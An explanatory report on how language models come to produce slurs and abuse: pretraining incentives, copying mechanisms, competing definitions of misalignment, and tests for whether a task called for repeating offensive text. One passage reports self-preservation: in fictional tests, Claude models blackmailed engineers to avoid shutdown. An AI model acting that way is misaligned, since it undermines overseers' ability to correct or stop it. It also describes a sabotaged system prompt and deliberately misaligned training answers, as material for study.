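# Telling repeated training text from failed safety training in language models

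## How a language model comes to repeat offensive text

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they sometimes produce slurs, threats or abuse. Suppose a user types the opening of an old joke about a man from a neighbouring country and asks a chatbot to finish it, and the punchline it gives contains an ethnic slur. An investigator would consider two explanations. The first is faithful reproduction, in which the model repeated a joke that appeared on many web pages in its training data. The second is that the developer trained the model not to produce slurs, and the training failed.

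A language model can produce an offensive punchline both because it is repeating training text and because its safety training failed. Researchers have no standard procedure for weighing these two explanations, and the relevant tests come from separate published studies. The tests all depend on a few facts about how developers build these models.

### Prediction and the stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chang and Bergen's survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which might split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". The model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Many systems pick partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a slur in one run and a polite refusal in the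 next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the model's probability for a whole passage, even one that it never outputs.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge corpus, mostly web text, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to give more probability to the token that came next in the text. The usual measure of error for one token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "to be or not to". A model that confidently predicts "the" has a large error, and the adjustment moves probability towards "be".

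Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but, as CSET notes, has trouble refusing harmful requests. Post-training is everything after that, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The model usually learns to do this by imitating example answers, by learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which a score rewards some answers over others. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse or avoid harmful output. In CSET's example, someone prompts the model for hate speech, the model produces it, a human marks the response as bad, and the resulting adjustment makes such output less likely. The adjustment does not undo the model's earlier training on the pages from which it learnt the words.

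*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team released the data and the intermediate versions as well as the finished models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Two much shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens and one of 50 or 100 billion, to produce what the team calls the base model. For the larger model, pretraining and these two stages together took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The 100-billion-token stage deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning. This complicates comparisons between a base model and its finished version, because an Olmo base model has already been trained on a little of the material that people associate with post-training.

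### Why pretraining rewards repetition

The error, −log *p*, depends only on the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, not on whether that token is decent, true or wise. Suppose the joke's last line occurs ten times in the corpus, ending nine times with a slur and once with a harmless word. The average error is lowest, at about 0.33 in natural logarithms, when the model gives the slur a probability of 0.9 and the harmless word 0.1. With the probabilities reversed, the average error would be about 2.08, and further training would push the model back towards the slur. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists offensive comments, falsehoods, personal information and buggy code among the things that models learn to imitate in this way.

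How much such material a corpus contains depends on how it is defined. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to label three million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, an unfiltered crawl of the web, and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. The model labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. It labelled only 0.2% or 0.3% of the pages in each corpus as hateful or violent, but it was less reliable in this category. Judged against human labels, 73% of the pages it flagged as hateful or violent were flagged correctly, and it found 61% of the pages that it should have flagged. The researchers attribute these errors to pages that only report hateful statements. Even 0.2% of a corpus of Olmo's size would be more than ten billion tokens, if these pages are about as long as others.

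Developers often filter a corpus for quality, but this can leave most of the harmful text in place. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how quality filters affected sentences that other filters had classed as harmful. A filter that took Wikipedia as its standard removed 15% of all sentences but only 6.5% of the harmful ones. Another, which used a web collection called OpenWebText as its standard, removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of the harmful ones. Both filters therefore raised the share of harmful sentences in the corpus. Developers also can't simply delete every page that contains a slur, because that would remove news reports, court records and histories of racism.

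Mendu and colleagues took 10,376 passages from web pages, cut each at a point that maximised the risk of a toxic continuation, and gave the first part to six base models. Each toxicity label covered the opening and continuation together. About 10% of these combined texts were labelled toxic when the opening was harmless, and 76% when the opening was toxic. The 76% overstates what the models contributed, because a toxic opening could make the whole text count as toxic even if the continuation was mild. Chang and Bergen report that models without safety training often produce toxic text within 25 samples, even when the prompt is innocuous or empty.

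### Three routes from source to output

In the simplest case, the model repeats a passage it has memorised. Given the first line of a joke, for example, it continues with the punchline that appears on hundreds of joke sites. This is more likely when the passage occurs often in the training corpus or when the user supplies its beginning.

A model can also reproduce a learned pattern that has no single source. If a user asks for a new joke about the same nationality, the model can write one that appears on no web page but has the same target, structure and vocabulary as thousands that do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a harmless example of the same ability, in which a model that has trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry can produce new material in a similar style. Models probably repeat offensive patterns in this way more often than they copy a specific text.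 In the research that Chang and Bergen survey, longer stretches of model-written text were more novel than those in human writing, except for occasional memorised passages.

Learned patterns make it harder to say when a model has faithfully reproduced its training data. Every output depends on that data in some way, so the claim that a model "only repeated its training data", read loosely, is true of every output and explains nothing. The claim is informative when the output matches, in wording or substance, a passage or recognisable family of passages that an investigator can identify.

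Finally, a model can repeat offensive text from its prompt rather than from its training corpus. For example, if a user pastes in an abusive e-mail and asks for a tidier version, the model may keep a slur from the original. It can also repeat text from a web page that the system has retrieved, because that text is added to the prompt before the model responds. Some of the offensive posts by Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, were copied from its input in this way.

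Researchers partly understand how models do such copying. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, known as induction heads, raise the probability of token B when token A appears and B followed A earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) stresses that this rule operates on the text in front of the model and not on the training data, which is why it works for arbitrary sequences and why a newly coined slur is as easy to copy as an old one. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences that no corpus would contain, and counted 13 to 15 such heads.

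Models can copy the meaning of a text without copying its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words by meaning, which models use in tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A model can therefore copy an insult from a French letter in the prompt into an English answer, even if an investigator finds no matching string in the two texts.

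### Where the text came from, and why nothing stopped it

Suppose a chatbot prints an offensive joke, and a search finds the punchline on three hundred sites in the training data. This is strong evidence of the joke's provenance, meaning whether it came from the training data, the prompt, a retrieved page, or none of these. It does not explain why the chatbot printed the joke. The same data contains thousands of other slurs, many of which the chatbot declines to produce because of its safety training. The joke's presence in the data therefore does not excuse a failure of that training. Similarly, proof that a safeguard failed does not establish whether the chatbot memorised the joke, composed it from learned patterns, or copied it from something the user had pasted in.

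When a model repeats a slur in a joke, an investigator has to ask where the behaviour came from and why safety training didn't prevent it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, faced the same two questions about a very different behaviour. In tests built on fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, Claude Opus 4 in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes two main hypotheses: post-training was accidentally rewarding the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training was failing to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second is largely responsible. On this account, post-training failed to discourage the blackmail because nearly all of the alignment training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, without the tool use that the tests involved. The evidence is partly indirect. When the company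 ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly before it levelled off.

### Four working labels

Researchers have no agreed names for the possible reasons nothing stopped the model from producing the text. The four names below are this report's own working labels, and readers will not find them used this way in the studies.

*Called-for repetition* occurs when the task requires the offensive text. For example, if a lawyer asks for an exact translation of a threatening letter that contains a slur, leaving out the slur would make the translation a bad one. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) take the same view of summaries, which they say should report a controversial claim as the source wrote it. This is the only kind of repetition for which the absence of a refusal may not be a failure.

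A *coverage gap* occurs when a model meets a kind of situation that its safety training did not cover and falls back on what it learnt in pretraining. Anthropic attributed the model's behaviour in the blackmail tests to such a gap.

With an *overridden safeguard*, safety training covered the situation, but an instruction or the surrounding text outweighed it. For a time, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up conspiracy claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. CSET attributes this to sabotage of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the conversation. The case counts as an overridden safeguard only if Grok's safety training had covered such claims. If it had not, there was no safeguard to override, and the case is closer to a coverage gap.

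*Trained-in behaviour* is harmful output that training after pretraining (post-training) made more likely. The best-documented example of this effect is a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins; use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. One optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, and model-written text containing the creatures turned up in the data for later training. The models had presumably learned the word "goblin" in pretraining, but post-training made them use it more often. A reward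 that happened to favour edgy jokes could make slurs more frequent in the same way.

Several labels can apply to one output. For instance, when a model finishes a user's joke with a slur, a reward for edgy humour may have made the slur more likely, and the user's half of the joke may have outweighed whatever training against slurs remained.

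## What counts as a malfunction and what as an alignment failure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what people say about a nearby town, and it answers with a sentence from an old forum post that contains a slur for the town's residents. The user did not ask for a slur, the developer did not want one, and a search finds the post in the training data. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about what to call the output. Some would say the model worked and the data was bad, while others would call the output an alignment failure, meaning the model's behaviour departs from what people wanted. Researchers at Google DeepMind put harmful outputs that are only mistakes in a separate class.

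Part of the disagreement comes from two questions that engineers ask about any system: whether it meets its specification, and whether the specification describes what people need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists research on "Defining the system's purpose" separately from "Assessing if the system works as specified". For example, a hospital lift that stops between floors has malfunctioned, but if it runs perfectly and doesn't serve the wards, the specification is bad.

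It is less clear what counts as a chatbot's specification. It could be the pretraining objective, which rewards accurate prediction, the scores the developer used in post-training, or a written document that defines how the model should behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a document a behaviour specification, and several companies publish theirs at least in part. The sentence from the forum post can satisfy the pretraining objective but break the written rules.

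### The model worked and the data was bad

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when a correct program gives a bad result because its input was bad. Tufekci (2025), in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, reasoned similarly about Grok after it praised Hitler. The saying appears only in the headline, but she writes that language models "are what they eat". She calls them "plausibility engines" that take in huge collections of text, including the vilest parts of the internet, and generate whatever seems most plausible.

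The best argument for blaming the data is that the model did what pretraining rewarded. A model that gave the slur a lower probability than its frequency in the training data would predict that data less well. Calling the slur a malfunction would be like calling a calculator broken because it correctly added the wrong figures. The argument also explains the slur without assuming that the model is hostile to the town, and it points to the corpus, which the developer can change.

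But the comparison with a calculator fails, because a calculator is given its figures after it is built, while a language model's training data determines the model's parameters and is therefore part of how the developer built it. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, counts everything a designer supplies, including the data, as part of the specification. It attributes undesired behaviour to a gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. The paper gives the web data behind large language models as an example of such a gap, which it calls data misspecification, and says this gap caused the offensive outputs of the models of the time.

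Kenton and colleagues recognise that designers don't have full control over a corpus of this size. Auditing it would be expensive, so designers use an existing collection that may not capture what they want the model to predict. OpenAI tried to improve the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with an automatic filter that favoured pages resembling a curated collection, but researchers had found evidence of bias in that collection too. These difficulties may partly excuse the designers, but the fault is still within the system. A system can therefore be misaligned even when the fault lies in its data.

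The saying fits better when the offensive text comes from the prompt. If a lawyer asks a model to translate a threatening letter, the letter is an input to a finished program, and a threatening translation is the correct output.

Some of Tufekci's own examples are also evidence that the data isn't the only cause. She cites research in which a little extra training on an unrelated subject led OpenAI's chatbot to praise Hitler, although its original training data had not changed. She also describes how Google's Gemini, instructed not to depict mostly white men, produced images of Black Nazis and female popes, which are unlikely to have been common in its data. And she says that a model trained only on the best peer-reviewed science would still produce text that is plausible but not necessarily true. Her column supports the claim that bad data causes much of the problem, but not that clean data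 would solve it.

### The objective was wrong

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They attribute the fault to what the developer trained the model to do. They call the language modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They also count unstated wishes among a user's intentions, such as the wish that the answer not be toxic. Someone who asks about a town, for example, does not want slurs in the answer, even if they do not say so.

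Korbak (2024) states the argument more exactly in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*. Pretraining will push the model towards some text its designers don't want unless every passage in the corpus is something an assistant ought to say. Korbak defines alignment as the problem of specifying an objective that represents the designers' intended goal, so the mismatch between the pretraining objective and that goal is an alignment failure by definition.

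Korbak's list of alignment failures begins with offensive language, including insults, profanities and threats. It also includes verbatim training text, but as a violation of privacy, because the text may contain a living person's address or password. A chatbot that copies an offensive forum post word for word therefore fails because the post is offensive. Copying a harmless recipe just as exactly would not count as a failure under his list. On this account, a model that imitates the forum more accurately is further from what its designers wanted.

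If the objective is at fault, changing it should improve the model's behaviour even when the pretraining stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the outputs of different models, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

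The better objective made the model much more useful to people. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The effect on toxicity was much smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

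Calling the objective misaligned doesn't help an investigator explain why a particular output occurred, because every base model is then misaligned with the purposes of a chatbot, even one that has never produced a slur. Whether the label applies also depends on what the designers want. A historian who trains a model on 1930s newspapers to study prejudice wants it to reproduce that prejudice, so the imitation objective is the right one for her. Korbak says that by human preferences he means those of the system's designers. Ouyang and colleagues similarly say that they aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

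Safety-trained chatbots raise a further difficulty, because their developers have already added another objective to imitation. Korbak's analysis of reinforcement learning shows how much of the imitation remains. Developers commonly combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The model that does best on this combined objective gives a passage *x* the probability

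π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Here π₀(*x*) is the probability under the original model, *r*(*x*) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for an answer with a slur by the formula for a harmless answer removes *Z*:

odds of the slur after training = odds before training · exp((*r*(slur) − *r*(harmless))/β)

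Suppose these are the only two possible answers, and the original model favours the slur by nine to one. If the reward for the harmless answer is 5β higher, the probability of the slur falls from 90% to about 6%. If it is 10β higher, the probability falls to about 0.04%, or roughly one answer in 2,400. The probability stays above zero for any finite difference in reward.

Real training only approximates this ideal, but the formula supports those who say the model worked as built. A chatbot could do as well as possible on its post-training objective and still print the slur occasionally. Under Korbak's definition, this would still be an alignment failure if the designers wanted no slurs at all, because the objective would not represent their goal. For such cases, he describes an alternative target that gives forbidden text zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other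 text unchanged.

### Misalignment as knowing harm

In Google DeepMind's plan *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "misalignment" more narrowly. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. If it did not know that its output would lead to such harm, they call the output a mistake. Their present-day example of a mistake is an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. They acknowledge in a footnote that their definition covers only some of the concerns that other researchers have counted as part of alignment.

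Shah and colleagues draw the line here because they group risks by what would prevent them. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should reduce them. Greater ability does not protect against a system that acts against its developer, so for that danger they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider. The same reasoning applies to the slur about the town. If the chatbot printed the word because it didn't register it as an insult, a more capable model would probably avoid it, but a more capable model might still print the word if the chatbot had registered the insult and printed it anyway.

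Much then depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues say they use in a very expansive sense. They replace it with a more precise test, under which an output is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny but reaches a user at a funeral. The joke is a mistake because nobody had told the system about the funeral.

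The short and precise definitions can classify the forum post differently. If "knowingly" has its everyday meaning, a chatbot that repeats the sentence has made a mistake. But Shah and colleagues list incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons, and designers who don't want slurs would not endorse a forum full of them as a model for answers. Under the precise definition, repeating the slur is therefore misalignment. Shah and colleagues also classify biased loan decisions as misalignment, which doesn't require a hostile plan. The glue advice is harder to classify because the sarcastic suggestion also started as text someone else had written.

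Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and are not a categorisation, so a case that is hard to place does not refute their scheme. They designed it for harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, not for slurs. A case such as Claude's blackmail of fictional engineers is much closer to what they have in mind. Some of their defences suit a parroted slur poorly. Monitoring might catch it, but restricting the model's access to computer systems would make no difference.

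Kenton and colleagues had already given a reason in 2021 not to base a definition on a system's state of mind. Three of the six people who wrote that paper also worked on the 2025 plan. They considered the narrower goal of building a system that intends to do what a human wants, but noted that no one knew how to express intent mathematically, that it was unclear whether current systems had intent at all, and that people would not know whether to trust a system's answer if they asked it. Their account of harmful content concerns what the system does and whether the designers meant it to.

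The precise test in the 2025 plan partly meets this objection, because it does not rely on the model's own account of itself. A factor can count as an intrinsic reason even if the model cannot put it into words, as long as researchers could predict it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If a probe could predict that the chatbot was about to print an insult, the relevant information was present, though the chatbot may not have used it. OpenAI's researchers proposed a related criterion for Codex, a code-writing model. Their criterion depends partly on whether the model could have given the answer the user wanted.

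### How official documents classify such outputs

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malfunction and misalignment can overlap. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability challenges and possible loss of control. Shah and colleagues class unintended, active loss of control as misalignment, so a system that escaped its developer's control would be misaligned in their scheme and malfunctioning in the international report's.

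The summaries of the report don't mention slurs. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on a law firm's blog, lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as reliability failures. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes malfunctions as risks from AI system failures, and says the results can include psychological harm and damage to a user's reputation. An unrequested slur fits this description reasonably well. If the user had coaxed the chatbot into producing the slur to harass someone, malicious use would be the better category.

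European law approaches the matter through consequences. The text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the definitions for the EU AI Act, defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of result:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
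- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 3 does not define "malfunctioning". The closest definitions are those of performance, which is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and of intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A reader could infer that a malfunction is a failure to achieve that purpose, in which case the provider's documents would set the standard. The definition hardly matters for a serious incident, though, because the words "incident or malfunctioning" also cover a harmful event in which the system worked exactly as its provider built it.

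Of the four results, a slur is most likely to lead to an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. A recruitment tool that insults applicants from one ethnic group might lead to a breach of equal-treatment law, but a single slur in a private chat about a town probably would not. Any duty to report also depends on the kind of system. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office under a different provision, Article 55(1)(c). Under these rules, the duty to report does not depend on whether the slur came from the training data.

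### One slur under each definition

The table shows how these definitions apply to the chatbot's answer about the town, assuming that the developer wanted no slurs and the user asked an ordinary question.

| Definition | How it classifies the slur | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Garbage in, garbage out", which the headline on Tufekci's column invokes | No malfunction: the model predicted its data well | Taking the developer's written rules as the specification |
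| Ouyang and colleagues: acting on the user's explicit and implicit intentions | Misaligned | The user wanted the post quoted |
| Kenton and colleagues: behaving as people want | Misaligned, through data misspecification | The user deliberately provoked the slur, which they treat as malicious use |
| Korbak: an objective that represents the designers' goal | Alignment failure | The objective was right and the model learnt a different goal, a problem he leaves out of scope |
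| Shah and colleagues, short definition: knowingly causing harm | Mistake, if the model did not register the insult | Evidence that the model did register it |
| Shah and colleagues, precise test: harm for intrinsic reasons | Misalignment, through incorrect training data | The harm depended on context that the model lacked |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Probably a malfunction, under reliability | The user provoked the slur in order to cause harm |
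| EU AI Act, Article 3 | Probably not a serious incident | The slur led to one of the four listed results |

One way to tell whether two people disagree only about words is to ask whether they expect different results from the same experiment. Someone who blames the data and someone who blames the objective would both expect a model to print the slur less often if its corpus contained no such posts, or if the corpus stayed the same but the objective penalised slurs. The output needed both the post and an objective that rewarded imitating it. The two people are blaming different parts of one causal chain, so their dispute over the word "malfunction" is verbal. They may still disagree about which part the developer should change, but that depends on how much each change would cost and what side effects it would have, which they can measure.

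The two readings of Shah and colleagues also differ over how much the word "know" should cover, but applying either reading requires facts about the case. Suppose the forum post used the name of a local river as an insult, and the insulting sense appeared nowhere else in the corpus. The model might then have had no basis for recognising the insult, and "mistake" would be a fair description even on the precise test. The model is much less likely to be ignorant of a notorious slur that appears in thousands of hostile posts and in articles condemning it. An investigator could look for evidence of what the model knows by asking it about the word in a separate conversation or by training a probe.

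The developer's requirements are also a matter of fact. A written specification might forbid slurs altogether or allow them in quotations, and the chatbot's answer might or might not count as a quotation.

None of the definitions shows whether safety training had made a slur less likely in this situation or, if it had, why the slur still appeared. Two developers could both call the output an alignment failure under Korbak's definition, yet one might need to extend safety training to a new language and the other to remove a faulty reward.

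### What the working labels predict

Unlike the definitions, the four working labels describe different mechanisms, so an investigator would expect to observe different things under each. Korbak's formula gives a rough way to derive some of these expectations. For a given prompt, the odds of the slur after post-training depend on the odds beforehand and on whether the reward favours the slur or the harmless answer.

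In a coverage gap, post-training has taught the model nothing about this kind of situation. The reward difference is effectively close to zero, so the finished model prints the slur about as often as the base model does. With trained-in behaviour, the reward favours the slur, so the finished model prints it more often. The rate can also rise with called-for repetition, because raters will usually prefer a faithful translation to one that leaves words out. An investigator therefore can't tell from a higher rate alone whether the reward was harmful or legitimate, and first needs to know whether the task required the word.

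A prompt can override a safeguard even when the reward favours the harmless answer, by raising the odds of the slur too far for the safeguard to offset. A reward difference of 5β reduces the probability of a slur from 90% to about 6%. If hostile text in the prompt has first raised the odds to a thousand to one, the same difference leaves the probability at about 87%. Removing that text should make the slur rare again. An instruction can also produce the slur through the reward itself, if post-training rewarded obedience more than it penalised slurs.

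The formula describes the ideal result of one training method, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. The expectations in the table are inferences from the labels, not experimental findings. They assume that only one label applies, and a combination can hide the pattern. For example, if a reward for edgy humour raised the rate of slurs while safety training lowered it, the finished model could match the base model, which would look like a coverage gap.

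| Test | Called-for repetition | Coverage gap | Overridden safeguard | Trained-in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task need the offensive text? | Yes; leaving it out makes the answer worse | No | No | No |
| Change the instructions or the surrounding text | The slur disappears when the task no longer needs it | The slur survives rewording, but becomes rare in situations that safety training covered | The slur becomes rare once the instruction or hostile text is gone | The slur continues across many unrelated prompts |
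| Search for the source | Usually in the prompt | A matching passage, or many similar ones, in the pretraining data | In the prompt or the pretraining data; no firm prediction | Similar examples, or high scores for them, in the post-training data |
| Compare the base model with the finished model | Both repeat the text; the finished model may do so more reliably | Similar rates in this situation | The finished model is much lower without the instruction or hostile text, and closer to the base model with it | The finished model is higher |
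| Could the model have answered otherwise? | Yes, but less faithfully | Often, if someone explicitly asks for a clean answer | Yes; a clean answer is its usual response | Often, but it needs an explicit request |
| Change the training data and retrain | More training in refusal makes the model worse at the task | Safety examples from this kind of situation reduce the slurs | Examples in which the model keeps to its rules under similar pressure reduce the slurs | Removing the examples or reward responsible reduces the slurs |

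## Checking whether the task called for the repetition

When a chatbot prints a slur, an investigator should first read the whole conversation to see whether the task called for repeating it, as when the lawyer wanted a threatening letter translated. This check requires no access to the model or its training data.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, contrast "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word to talk about fruit, with "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quoting someone also counts as mention. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbour uses it, and the neighbour mentions it when telling a court what he shouted.

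A mention can still be objectionable. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether mentioning certain slurs is acceptable when a milder form is available, and that a speaker can use a quotation to avoid blame for the words. If a chatbot quotes a slur in full when the words "a slur" would have been enough, the developer may count the answer as a failure.

Translation is harder to classify using this distinction, and Gligorić and colleagues left it out of their study. When a chatbot translates a threatening letter, the output usually has no quotation marks and keeps the first person, so "I know where you live" looks like the chatbot's own threat to anyone who sees only the output. The user's request shows that the words are the letter writer's.

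### What each task requires

Transcription and quotation require the exact words. A court transcript that replaces a slur with "neighbour" is wrong, because the slur may be evidence. A translation needs a word of similar meaning and force. Insults rarely have exact equivalents in another language, so someone who knows both languages may have to judge whether the model chose a harsher word than the original.

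A summary has to convey the substance of the source, but it can often leave out a slur. Suppose a moderator asks for a summary of a forum post that calls a town's residents by a slur and says shops should refuse to serve them. "The author insults the residents and wants shops to turn them away" is faithful and doesn't contain the word, whereas "The author has concerns about the residents" hides the post's content. If the moderator had asked for a tidier version of the post, it would be harder to say whether the slur belonged in the answer.

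With the requirements of the task in mind, an investigator can ask four questions about the output:

- **Did the user supply the text?** If the slur was in the pasted post, the model had something to reproduce. If the user only described the post, the model supplied the word itself.
- **Does the output attribute the words?** In a summary or an essay, the reader needs to see whose opinion it is. In a translation, the request usually makes this clear.
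- **Does the output endorse them?** A sentence such as "he has a point about these people" is the model's own contribution, however accurate the translation before it.
- **Does the output add to them?** If the source contains one slur and the translation contains three, the task explains at most one of them.

### Scoring endorsement separately from repetition

An investigator can give each output one score for how closely it follows the source and another for whether it endorses the source or makes it worse. A single offensiveness score can't distinguish an exact translation from one followed by approval, because both contain the slur. The table applies the two scores to a request to translate the forum post.

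| Output | Faithful to the post? | Endorses or worsens it? | Called for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact translation | Yes | No | Yes |
| An exact translation with a separate note that one word is a slur | Yes | No | Yes, though the user may not want the note |
| An exact translation, then "he has a point" | Yes, up to the comment | Yes | The translation only |
| A translation with two extra slurs | No | Yes | The original slur only |
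| A translation that quietly replaces the slur with "residents" | No | No | No; the user doesn't know about the change |
| A refusal | No translation | No | No, but the user can see the failure |

A model can endorse harmful text without repeating any of it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes deliberately misaligned answers that researchers generated for training experiments. In one type of task, the user supplies a draft message, a forum thread or two opposing replies and asks for an evaluation. The misaligned answer praises the more dangerous option, or rewrites a cautious passage to sound more persuasive and removes the warning. A search for added slurs would miss both, so the investigator also needs to check what the model removed and which side it took.

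The researchers used a language model to score each candidate answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They generally kept answers that scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For summaries, they raised the alignment limit to 40, perhaps because a summary leaves a model less room to give bad advice of its own.

### Classifiers that confuse mention with use

An investigator with thousands of outputs can't read them all, so the usual solution is a classifier, a program that labels text as hateful or harmless. Gligorić and colleagues tested whether such programs could recognise counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or false claims and often repeat part of the claim to refute it. They took pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, and asked OpenAI's models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of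 the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation.

These mistakes were associated with wrong labels in a second test. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to detect harmful text, it classed 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Across both kinds of reply, the error rate was 15.8% where GPT-4 had confused mention with use and 4.5% where it had not. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people who quote word for word tend to quote harsher language.

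The researchers removed most of the errors by giving GPT-4 a definition of the distinction, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. The share of replies that it wrongly called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech that it caught fell only from 80% to 77.6%. GPT-4 is now an old model and the study concerned social media replies, so these rates may not hold for current classifiers or for chatbot outputs. But no classifier can recognise a faithful translation of a threat from the output alone. An investigator should also give the classifier the request and the source text, and check a sample of its labels by hand.

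### What developers' rules allow

A developer's published rules can help establish whether it wanted the model to repeat the text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such set of rules. These rules can be more permissive about transforming text that the user supplies than about writing new text. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model may transform a user's text that contains restricted content, such as dangerous information or sensitive personal data, but not text that contains prohibited content, which covers only sexual content involving minors. A translation request therefore justifies repeating restricted content but never prohibited content. A slur for a town's adult residents is not prohibited content.

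In the same summary, thezvi lists instructions in order of authority, with untrusted text last. If a pasted letter counts as untrusted text, a line in it such as "make this more insulting" ranks below the user's request for a plain translation. The task then doesn't call for any insults the model adds because of that line, even though the user supplied the letter.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) distinguishes rules that neither developers nor users can override from defaults that they can. If translating a slur is only a default, a company with a children's homework app could instruct the model to omit slurs, and an exact translation would then be a failure in that app. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets the general aim of giving users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. OpenAI revises the document, so an investigator should use the version that applied when the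 model produced the output. Other developers may divide fixed rules from defaults differently.

### Models that alter what they should report

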